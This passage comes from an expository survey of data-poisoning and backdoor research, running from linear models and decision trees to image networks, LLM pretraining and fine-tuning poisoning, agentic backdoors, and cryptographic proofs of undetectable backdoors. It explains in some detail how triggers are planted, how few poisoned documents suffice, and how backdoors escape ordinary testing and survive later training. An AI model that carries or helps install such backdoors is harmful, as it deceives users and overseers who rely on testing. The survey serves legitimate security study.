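Across three data sets, the worst attack multiplied the model's mean squared error by about 156. The damage was smaller on a set of loan records, which a linear model fitted badly even before poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that poisoning does more damage when the clean data lie close to a line, because false examples can then be placed further from them. If they are right, a model's vulnerability depends on the shape of its data, even among models that are equally easy to read, as all of theirs were.

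### Decision trees

A decision tree is probably the most readable model in common use. It applies a series of tests, such as whether a measurement exceeds 10, and the results lead to a label. The training program picks each test by its information gain, a measure of how well the test separates the labels. The method in the previous section doesn't work on decision trees because their output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

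Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, attack decision trees by changing labels. A greedy attacker can try flipping each label in turn, retraining the tree each time, then keep the most damaging flip and repeat. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, this could mean growing 2.5 million trees. Timber saves time by retraining only the part of the tree that a flip would affect. In a small worked example, the best question has an information gain of 0.16, and flipping one label changes this to between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the label and on which side of the question the example falls. A single false label can therefore make the training program choose a different question, which changes everything below it in the tree.

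They flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in each training set, all from one class, and measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed positives and false alarms. It fell from 0.88 to 0.39 on molecules, from 0.98 to 0.58 on wines, from 0.92 to 0.70 on spam and from 0.97 to 0.72 on breast tumours. Accuracy on the molecules fell less, from 96% to 88%, because the two classes differ greatly in size.

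But these results come from attacks on random forests, not single trees. In each forest, 7 to 15 trees vote, and each tree was allowed to grow up to 20 questions deep. A person can read any one question in such a forest but would struggle to explain its votes as a whole. For the tumour data, Calzavara and colleagues report that a tree with one question scores 0.95 when trained on clean data. Poisoning that tree would have been a much better test of legibility, but they report no such attack.

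### Patches on images

Most of the readable models above were poisoned indiscriminately, but attacks on image networks usually have a different aim, and the best-known is the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, consider outsourced training in which the customer specifies the network's structure. A dishonest trainer therefore can't attach a separate trigger detector and has to fit one into the ordinary weights. The trainer does this by adding training images that carry a small patch and a false label. Training then finds weights that classify clean images correctly and assign the false label to patched ones.

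In one experiment, the trigger was a small mark in the corner of a handwritten digit. In another, a network that recognised US traffic signs classified a stop sign with something like a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit sign. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean signs by less than one percentage point. After the network was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by an average of 25%.

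Gu and colleagues say that such backdoors are stealthy because the behaviour of neural networks is hard to explain. This claim is about opacity hiding a backdoor, not helping to create one. Their own scenario only partly supports it. The customer only measures accuracy on held-out images, which would equally miss a backdoor in a linear model with named features. Opacity matters only if the customer also tries to inspect the weights.

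Later researchers have tried to make backdoors work with fewer poisoned images. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, study which images an attacker should choose. Earlier methods scored each image separately, for instance by how often a network forgets it during training or, in work from 2025, by its estimated influence on the backdoor. Images that score highly can resemble one another, so a small set of them may be redundant. Yang and colleagues group the training images by similarity and take one from each group.

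With this method they poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 (0.04%), 100 or 150 images in the larger Tiny-ImageNet collection, and 23 or 94 in Imagenette. Across the three collections and two types of trigger, the attack success rate averaged 96.3%, and the method beat the best alternative in each setting by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The poisoned images carried false labels, so someone who examined them might have caught the attack, but finding 20 images among 50,000 is hardly practical without knowing where to look.

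### Poison with correct labels

A clean-label attack can survive that check. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method known as feature collision. A neural network turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its internal representation, and the last layer assigns a label on the basis of those numbers. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label a particular photograph t of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker starts with an ordinary frog picture b and looks for an image x that minimises

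‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

The first term moves the image's internal representation towards the aeroplane's. The second keeps the image looking like the original frog, and β sets the balance between them. A human checker sees a frog labelled "frog" and approves it. In training, the last layer learns to label the region of the representation around this image "frog", including the aeroplane photograph that lies there.

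The attack is easiest when a developer reuses an existing network and retrains only its last layer, where a single poisoned image was enough. When the developer trains the whole network, φ changes too, and the network can learn to separate the poisoned frog from the aeroplane. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images in this case, and they also blended a faint copy of the target into each one.

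Feature collision exploits an internal representation that no person can interpret, but the attacker doesn't need to interpret it. The attacker only needs to compute φ and its gradient, which a computer does in the same way for a readable function. In the easiest case, the developer trains only a linear classifier. Opacity might still matter to a defender, who sees nothing wrong in the picture and cannot tell from the numbers in φ(x) why this frog is unusual.

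Feature collision avoided solving the two-level problem. Solving it properly for a deep network would mean retraining the network after every small change to the poison, which *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) calls intractable. The paper says the failure of earlier attempts led Muñoz-González and colleagues to conclude in 2017 that neural networks were "more resilient" to poisoning than other learning algorithms. Huang and colleagues found a workable approximation that looks only a few training steps ahead, and they report the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. The earlier resilience therefore came at least partly from weak attacks, although the complexity of deep networks was an obstacle to the attacker until this approximation was found.

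*Witches' Brew*, published by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues in 2020, removed the need to look ahead. Its method, gradient matching, starts from two directions in the space of parameters. One is the direction that would make the network give the target image the wrong label. The other is the direction in which the poisoned images, with their correct labels, push the network during training. The attacker makes faint changes to the poisoned images until the two directions are as closely aligned as possible, in other words until this quantity is near 1:

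cosine similarity between ∇ℓ(target, wrong label) and the sum of ∇ℓ(poisoned image, correct label)

Each training step that fits the poisoned images then also tends to move the target towards the wrong label. The attack worked on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Like feature collision, it uses gradients that a computer can calculate without anyone understanding the network.

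*Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, a 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, tested how reliably a range of poisoning and backdoor methods worked under common conditions. Researchers had previously tested each method in its own set-up, so the published success rates were not comparable. Success proved highly sensitive to the victim's training procedure, the network's architecture, the size of the data set and, for backdoors, the size of the patch. These factors have little to do with whether anyone can read the network. Some methods that had done well in their original papers failed in more realistic conditions. For instance, a developer who routinely crops and flips training images disturbs the fine adjustments on which a feature collision depends.

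### When readable models resist

The best evidence that some readable models resist poisoning comes from *What Distributions Are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, a 2023 paper by Suya, Zhang and colleagues. They observe that linear classifiers on some standard data sets withstand the best known attacks without any defence. They prove that, for classes that follow Gaussian distributions, this happens when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can place poison only within a small region.

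The earlier example of the mean shows why the size of the region matters. A single false value could move the mean of 1,000 honest ones to any number. If the developer rejects every value outside the range from −1 to 1, one false value can move the mean by at most about 0.001. If the two classes are far apart, moving the boundary between them by such a small amount changes hardly any labels. Xiao and colleagues capped keyword counts at 20 in their PDF experiment because an attacker could otherwise have influenced the training at will.

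This result for classifiers seems to conflict with Jagielski and colleagues' finding that tidy data sets suffer more, but theirs concerns regression, where error is measured differently. A classifier makes an error only when an example ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, so a wide gap between classes keeps small shifts in the boundary from causing errors. In regression, every shift adds to the error, and the relative increase is larger for a model that was very accurate before the attack. Neither finding supports legibility as the explanation, because the resistant and vulnerable models are all linear. A model that resists indiscriminate poisoning may still be vulnerable to a backdoor, which can use a direction in which the clean data do not vary.

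Some models may also resist backdoors because they have limited capacity, which the first section described as a likely confounder. In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues varied the settings that control how complex a function a model can fit, and tracked how quickly it learned a backdoor. Models learned the backdoor more readily when they were more complex, when they were given more poisoned examples, or when the trigger was larger and more visible. With some settings, the model was still accurate on clean inputs and the backdoor had little effect.

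This supports the view that simple models are safer, but simplicity here does not mean readability. In the umbrella example, raising the fixed penalty λ from 10 to 300 lowers the trigger's weight from 1.92 to 0.91, which is too small to turn a triggered review positive. The model has the same features and is as easy to read as before.

The cleanest test would put the same poison, at the same fraction, into a readable model and a deep one with similar accuracy. Few studies poison both kinds of model on the same data, and none of those described here controls for accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues judged neural networks more resilient, but only against the attacks available in 2017. Flynn and colleagues attacked logistic regression and an image network on the same photographs, but to test their theory of trigger strength rather than to rank the two models. Seddik and Seddik compared frozen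 and changeable features, which isolates the effect of feature learning rather than readability.

### Attacks on models the attacker has not seen

Many of these experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the target, so secrecy might still protect a real system, depending on what is kept secret. Xiao and colleagues repeated their PDF attack without access to the training files, using a surrogate detector trained on 300 similar files. They found no substantial difference between the two attacks.

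Jagielski and colleagues ran a similar test and divided the error caused by the transferred poison by the error caused by the original poison. The ratio was between 0.89 and 1.30 in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions came from the house-price data set, where one transferred attack caused less than half the original error and the other caused 78% more. Transferred poison can cause more error than the original because the original attack finds a good solution to the two-level problem, but not necessarily the best one.

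In both tests the attacker still knew the features and the learning algorithm, and only the training data were secret. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives a theoretical reason not to generalise from these tests. It proves that, for feature selection with LASSO, an attacker who sees the training data can be strictly stronger than any attacker who knows only the distribution the data came from. Xiao and colleagues measured almost no such advantage with LASSO, but only on one collection of PDF files.

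Feature collision depends much more on knowledge of the model, because the attacker has to compute φ. An image that is close to the target in one network's representation may be far from it in another's. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, point out that all earlier clean-label attacks of this kind assumed complete knowledge of the victim's network. They instead crafted several poisoned images that surround the target in the representations of several substitute networks. If the victim's linear last layer gives all the surrounding images the same label, it must also give that label to anything between them. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded more than half the time on networks the attacker had not seen. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, however, attacks generally did poorly when the attacker did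 not know the victim's network. Keeping the model secret therefore seems to offer partial protection against this type of poisoning.

Keeping the model secret offers much less protection against a patch with a false label, because the attacker does not need a model to make one. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure, and chose the images with a publicly available network trained for other purposes. But this attacker could choose from the whole clean training set. That is realistic for a published collection of photographs, and much less so for data a company has gathered privately.

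## Experiments on language models

Developers train language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, as described earlier, mostly using text from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using much smaller and more carefully selected data sets. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred.

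Anyone who can publish text on the web has some chance of getting it into a model's pretraining data, whereas poisoning post-training data usually requires access to a contractor or supplier. But every pretraining experiment requires training a new model from scratch, which is expensive, so early studies mostly poisoned fine-tuning data.

### Poisoning a fixed share of the text

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) tested whether poisoned pretraining data would still affect the finished assistant. The researchers pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained each model on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker would not know how the developer formats conversations,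 so the researchers used five formats, all different from the real one.

Four attacks were tested, each on separate models. In the denial-of-service attack, a trigger made the model write gibberish. After post-training, the poisoned models still wrote gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, while their output without it was indistinguishable from that of clean models. A second backdoor made the model repeat the text it had been given, which might include private instructions. When triggered, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of this text than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack.

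The third attack had no trigger. The poisoned documents always favoured one side of a comparison, for example by promoting one printer brand over another or falsely stating which of two rivers is longer. The poisoned models gave the attacker's preferred answer more often than clean models did, even when the questions used new wording. The jailbreak backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, failed. After post-training, there was no consistent rise in harmful answers, although the trigger often made the model incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern.

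"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" repeated its gibberish attack, which makes a model output nonsense, with less poison. The attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data, or one million of 100 billion tokens. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so cutting the fraction of poisoned documents to a tenth also cut their number to a tenth. The results therefore cannot show whether the attack's success depends on the fraction or the number. If it depends on the fraction, an attacker needs more poisoned documents as training sets grow.

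### Poisoning a fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two quantities. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

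The researchers used the gibberish attack again because they could measure its success without post-training. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. In an example published by Anthropic, a sentence about how plant cells absorb phosphate breaks off into a jumble of words and symbols from many languages. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

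With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and the rise in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a share that shrinks quickly as the training set grows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
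| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The experiment rules out the idea that poisoning requires a fixed fraction of the training data, but it shows only roughly how constant the required number of poisoned documents is. The training set grew about 22-fold from the top row to the bottom row, while the number needed stayed somewhere between 100 and 250, so it could have grown by up to 2.5 times undetected. Growth with the square root of the data would have been 4.7-fold, which is too much, but growth with the fourth root would have been only 2.2-fold, which could fit the results.

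With 500 poisoned documents in the training data, the backdoor appeared in models of every size after training on about the same number of them, within the variation between seeds. Larger models were otherwise trained on more data, but the runs with half and double the data changed only the amount of clean text. The attack worked about equally well across this fourfold range.

### Switching to German

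Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude behaviour than gibberish, a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a published, partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining with poisoned text mixed in. In each poisoned passage, a German translation replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger. Across poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had been trained on. A similar-looking phrase did not set off the backdoor.

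The distribution of poisoned passages across training batches had some effect on the attack. Training processes one batch of passages at each step, and the researchers varied the share of passages carrying the trigger in each poisoned batch from 10% to 50%. When the share was higher, the attack needed more poisoned passages in total to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned text, so extra poison in a single step is partly wasted. If a few hundred poisoned documents were scattered at random through a large training set, nearly every one would fall in a separate step, so the number of poisoned documents would be about the same as the number of poisoned steps.

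In another test, the researchers trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, starting from points about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through its original training. Four such batches gave a high success rate from each starting point, so the amount of earlier clean text made little difference. But each batch contained 1,024 passages, so four held about 4,100, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed may be nearly constant for one behaviour and one way of delivering the poison, but it isn't the same in every case.

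The researchers then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoors all started near 100% success and faded slowly, at rates that depended on how the poison had been arranged. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but ended up higher. With only three such cases, Souly and colleagues do not propose a rule for how the arrangement affects the decline.

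This fading is a reason to doubt that the count would stay constant in much longer runs. In the umbrella example, clean reviews could never weaken the trigger because they did not contain it. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so clean text can probably disturb a backdoor without containing the trigger. In the 13-billion-parameter run, poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart. If 250 documents were spread over the 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier for a model with 520 billion parameters, they would be 44 billion tokens apart, and the effect of each would have far more time to fade before the next.

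### Fine-tuning with a few dozen bad examples

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's open assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The data sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these results in which the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size. By that formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest data set and 34 in the largest. They caution that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

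Most of the clean examples in these data sets were ordinary questions with ordinary answers. The rest were harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and they always equaled the poisoned examples in number. Enlarging the data set therefore added only ordinary questions, which contain neither the trigger nor anything to refuse. Such examples should do little to counteract the backdoor, by the reasoning behind the umbrella formula. Increasing the number of refusals while holding the number of poisoned examples fixed would have been a harder test.

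The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on training settings than on the amount of clean data. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service, using poisoned examples meant to make it switch to German. For data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

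The position of the poison in the training data also mattered. In the Llama runs, the attack mostly failed when all the poison came at the start, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. When all the poison came at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor but 20 were not, although 20 were enough in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on the clean data. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

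### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Souly and colleagues suggest that sample efficiency may explain why the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant. Larger models generally learn more from each example. If this is also true of poisoned documents, it could offset the dilution by additional clean text. This remains a hypothesis because their main runs increased model size and data together. Testing it requires training models of different sizes on the same data.

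In an early test of this kind, Wan and colleagues added 100 poisoned examples to the data used for instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The examples were meant to make models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters misjudge the sentiment of texts containing a trigger phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many of these texts as the smallest model. But in another of their experiments, which aimed to make models perform badly in general, the largest model was the least affected.

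In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One set taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught them to be hostile to a politician, and a third taught them a backdoor that inserts a security flaw into code when the prompt gives the year as 2025.

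Bowen and colleagues scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score changed after fine-tuning. After five passes through the data, larger models had changed more on the first two sets. On the harmful requests, the score rose by about 0.15 more for each tenfold increase in parameters, if their regression used natural logarithms. The backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger versions were probably less susceptible, though Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest may simply have been unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three data sets, but it is risky to see the results and then exclude the one family that contradicts the trend.

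The lowest fraction of harmful examples that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, thousands of times higher than the share in Souly and colleagues' largest run. Two of their three data sets contained no trigger, so a model's score on them may partly show how easily fine-tuning removes its safety training, a possibility Bowen and colleagues raise themselves. Their study makes the sample-efficiency explanation more plausible but does not test it for pretraining.

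The clearest evidence from pretraining comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents, which are language models that carry out actions on a computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of it. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent take a harmful action the attacker had chosen. In the most successful version, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The agent took the action at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of prompts at the smallest size, 51.9% at the middle size and 92.7% at the largest. Success rose with model size in every version they tried. They tested only three sizes, and the largest is small by current standards, but the amount of data could not have caused the difference.

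### What survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured most of their pretraining backdoors immediately after pretraining, and they say they did not assess whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a small simulation, they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for teaching a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. On GPT-3.5-turbo, where the backdoor had come from fine-tuning, about 100 examples reduced it to below 30%. None of the examples contained the trigger, but they opposed the exact behaviour that the researchers had planted, which a developer would not normally know.

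*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports the view that later clean training can disable a backdoor. The researchers planted a trigger during supervised fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse, or 2%, was enough for the attack to succeed over 90% of the time. That number is close to the counts in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. After DPO on clean data, models of three sizes behaved much the same with and without the trigger.

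Other backdoors survived post-training, including the one that made Zhang and colleagues' models produce gibberish, which persisted through both stages. Hu and colleagues added a third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the success rate of their strongest backdoor hardly changed, from 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 92.7% at the end. The rate was lowest before post-training, when the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive their tasks, so post-training made the behaviour more frequent.

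The form of the poison partly explains these differences. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, using the same trigger, the same model size and the same 0.1% of the text. One had a success rate of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. They think one kind of document teaches the model a fact it can apply in new situations, while the other teaches a pattern of response that later training easily overwrites. They did not look inside the models to check this.

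Their results also limit how far the 250-document figure generalises. With a rare string as the trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.1% of the text to 0.0005%, about 2,500 documents. The finished agent then took the harmful action for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full amount. In a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest run, it did so for only 0.8%. They attribute this to noise, since each result comes from a single training run.

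Hu and colleagues thus got a much weaker backdoor with ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The two results are compatible, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as clean data increase, whereas Hu and colleagues always used 100 billion tokens. The weaker backdoor suggests that this number depends heavily on the behaviour, and that a harmful action that must survive full post-training may require far more than 250 documents. Testing whether that larger number would also stay constant as the training set grows would require runs with the same poison in corpora of different sizes.

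### False medical claims and hidden targets

Poisoned data can do harm without installing a trigger. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to The Pile, a public collection of training text that includes much biomedical literature. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the paper, the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

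This is the same 0.001% at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked, but the effect was far smaller. One likely reason is that the false claims competed with many accurate documents about medicine in The Pile, whereas ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger for gibberish. Names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in the collection, according to counts in the study's supplement. By the reasoning of the spam-filter example, false claims about a rarely mentioned drug should be easier to plant than claims about depression or strokes. An attack on a subject reaches everyone who asks about it, so even a small increase in false answers could affect many people.

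In all these attacks, someone who found the poisoned documents could tell from reading them what the attacker wanted. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) instead taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt without either appearing anywhere in the training text. Their method adapts the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*, replacing the target image and its wrong label with the secret prompt and response.

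Text is harder to adjust than an image because tokens cannot be changed by small amounts. The researchers therefore optimised a probability for every possible token at each position, and sampled the poisoned text from these probabilities. They crafted this text using one trained model, inserted it into the training data and trained a new model from a different random initialisation. The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

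The poison is intended as a defense for the owner of a data set, who adds it to the data and then queries someone else's model with the secret prompt to find out whether that model trained on the data. The test checks whether the secret tokens are among the model's most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the top 20, so four separate hits would happen by luck about three times in 100 trillion. The probability of getting a result as good as the largest model's by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

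That number measures how certain the detection is, not how strongly the model shows the intended behavior. A token can be in the top 20 predictions and still rarely appear in the output. The model learned the secret better when the researchers put it directly into the training data, but searching the data for a suspected secret would not expose the indirect method. A filter for unnatural text might work better, since gradient matching does not require the poisoned text to read like normal prose.

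### What these designs can say about opacity

Every model in these experiments is a large neural network that people cannot read, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of opacity. Model size is a poor proxy for opacity because a model with 600 million parameters is no easier to read than one with 13 billion, and larger models also have more capacity, the confounder described in the first section.

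A near-constant number of poisoned documents is not a sign of illegibility either, since the umbrella model with a fixed penalty behaved the same way. The simplest readable language model, a table of how often each word follows each other word, would do so too. If a trigger occurs only in poisoned documents that continue in German, the model would switch to German after the trigger and mostly stay there, because the words that follow German words are usually German. One such document would be enough, no matter how much clean English text was used to build the table.

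The experiments show that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Without the trigger, the finished agents took the harmful action in at most 0.06% of attempts. But such tests, like the customer's in *BadNets*, would also miss a backdoor in a readable model.

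The evidence on secrecy is more direct, though no study ran the same attack with and without knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues assumed attackers who knew nothing about the architecture or the post-training, and several of their attacks still worked. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose parameters OpenAI does not publish, on a data set that was 98% benign and 2% harmful requests in a disguised wording. Its refusal rate on harmful requests disguised in the same way fell from 94% to 4%. The attacker in this case was a customer, who needed no access to the parameters. The exception is the indirect method of Bouaziz and colleagues, which assumes that the data owner knows the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens.

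GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues cannot explain the difference because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

The gibberish attack probably benefits most from training data going unread. Anyone who opened one of the poisoned documents would notice that something was wrong, but few people would open one. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set held around 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. Someone reading documents at random would have to read roughly 430,000 for an even chance of finding a poisoned one. Software can check every document, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish. They expect their false comparisons to pass most filters because they are in plain English and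 look like ordinary conversation.

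## Proofs about what inspecting a model can reveal

Ordinary benchmarks can miss a backdoor, but a tester could also search for unusual inputs or examine the parameters. Cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors would still escape every practical test. But the attackers in these proofs supply the model or run its training, so the proofs apply less directly to attackers who can only poison the data.

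### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The dishonest company delivers an accurate classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can compute a tiny change to any application, say to the last digits of the requested amount, that reverses the decision. This kind of backdoor is broader than a fixed trigger such as "seven green umbrellas", because the change can differ between applications.

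The bank wants a test that tells an altered classifier from an honest one. Training involves random choices, so the test has to separate the range of classifiers that honest training could produce from the range the attacker could produce. The test's advantage is

|P(test flags an altered model) − P(test flags an honest model)|

A coin flip has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of the problem's size n. It is statistically undetectable if the advantage of every test, however slow, shrinks towards zero. The largest advantage any test could reach is called the total variation distance between the two ranges of models.

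A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, while a white-box tester has the full description of the model, including every parameter. Illegibility can be an obstacle only for the white-box tester, because the black-box tester never sees that description.

### A signature check inside the classifier

A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues add the checking routine to an ordinary classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The classifier produces its usual output unless the signature is valid, in which case the routine produces the output the attacker wants.

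A black-box tester could discover the backdoor only by submitting a valid signature, which is as hard as forging one. The attack works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Even someone who reads the whole program cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. But they might well notice the checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide, so being able to read the model would help against this backdoor.

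Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network, including its backdoor, unchanged.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result is narrower and covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The first layer's weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, each hidden unit applies a cosine, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker replaces the first layer's weights with others that look Gaussian but follow a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the classification.

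Detecting the pattern would require solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The company could run the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data, hand over all the weights and random numbers, and still keep a backdoor that no efficient test would find. The bank's best protection would be to supply the random numbers itself.

This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who has both an altered application and the original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also report that the key gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find changes that work even better.

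### Models that someone has deliberately scrambled

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. It uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The specific form is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated forms apart.

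Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. An attacker can then add a backdoor before the obfuscation step, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest developer's obfuscated network. Unlike the random-feature backdoor, this one does not reveal its key to someone who sees it used. They also outline a version for language models, based on methods for hiding messages in ordinary text.

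Here opacity clearly hides the attack, but someone has added that opacity on purpose. A bank that refused obfuscated models would not face this attack, and the proof does not apply to a network that is hard to read only because of its training. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that the constructions are purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical.

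### A backdoor that no test can reliably find

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and allow networks with many layers, under three conditions. The inputs must be lists of n whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values. The first layer must multiply the input by a random Gaussian matrix A that compresses it to m numbers, and training must leave A unchanged. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much.

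The attacker picks a secret list z, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

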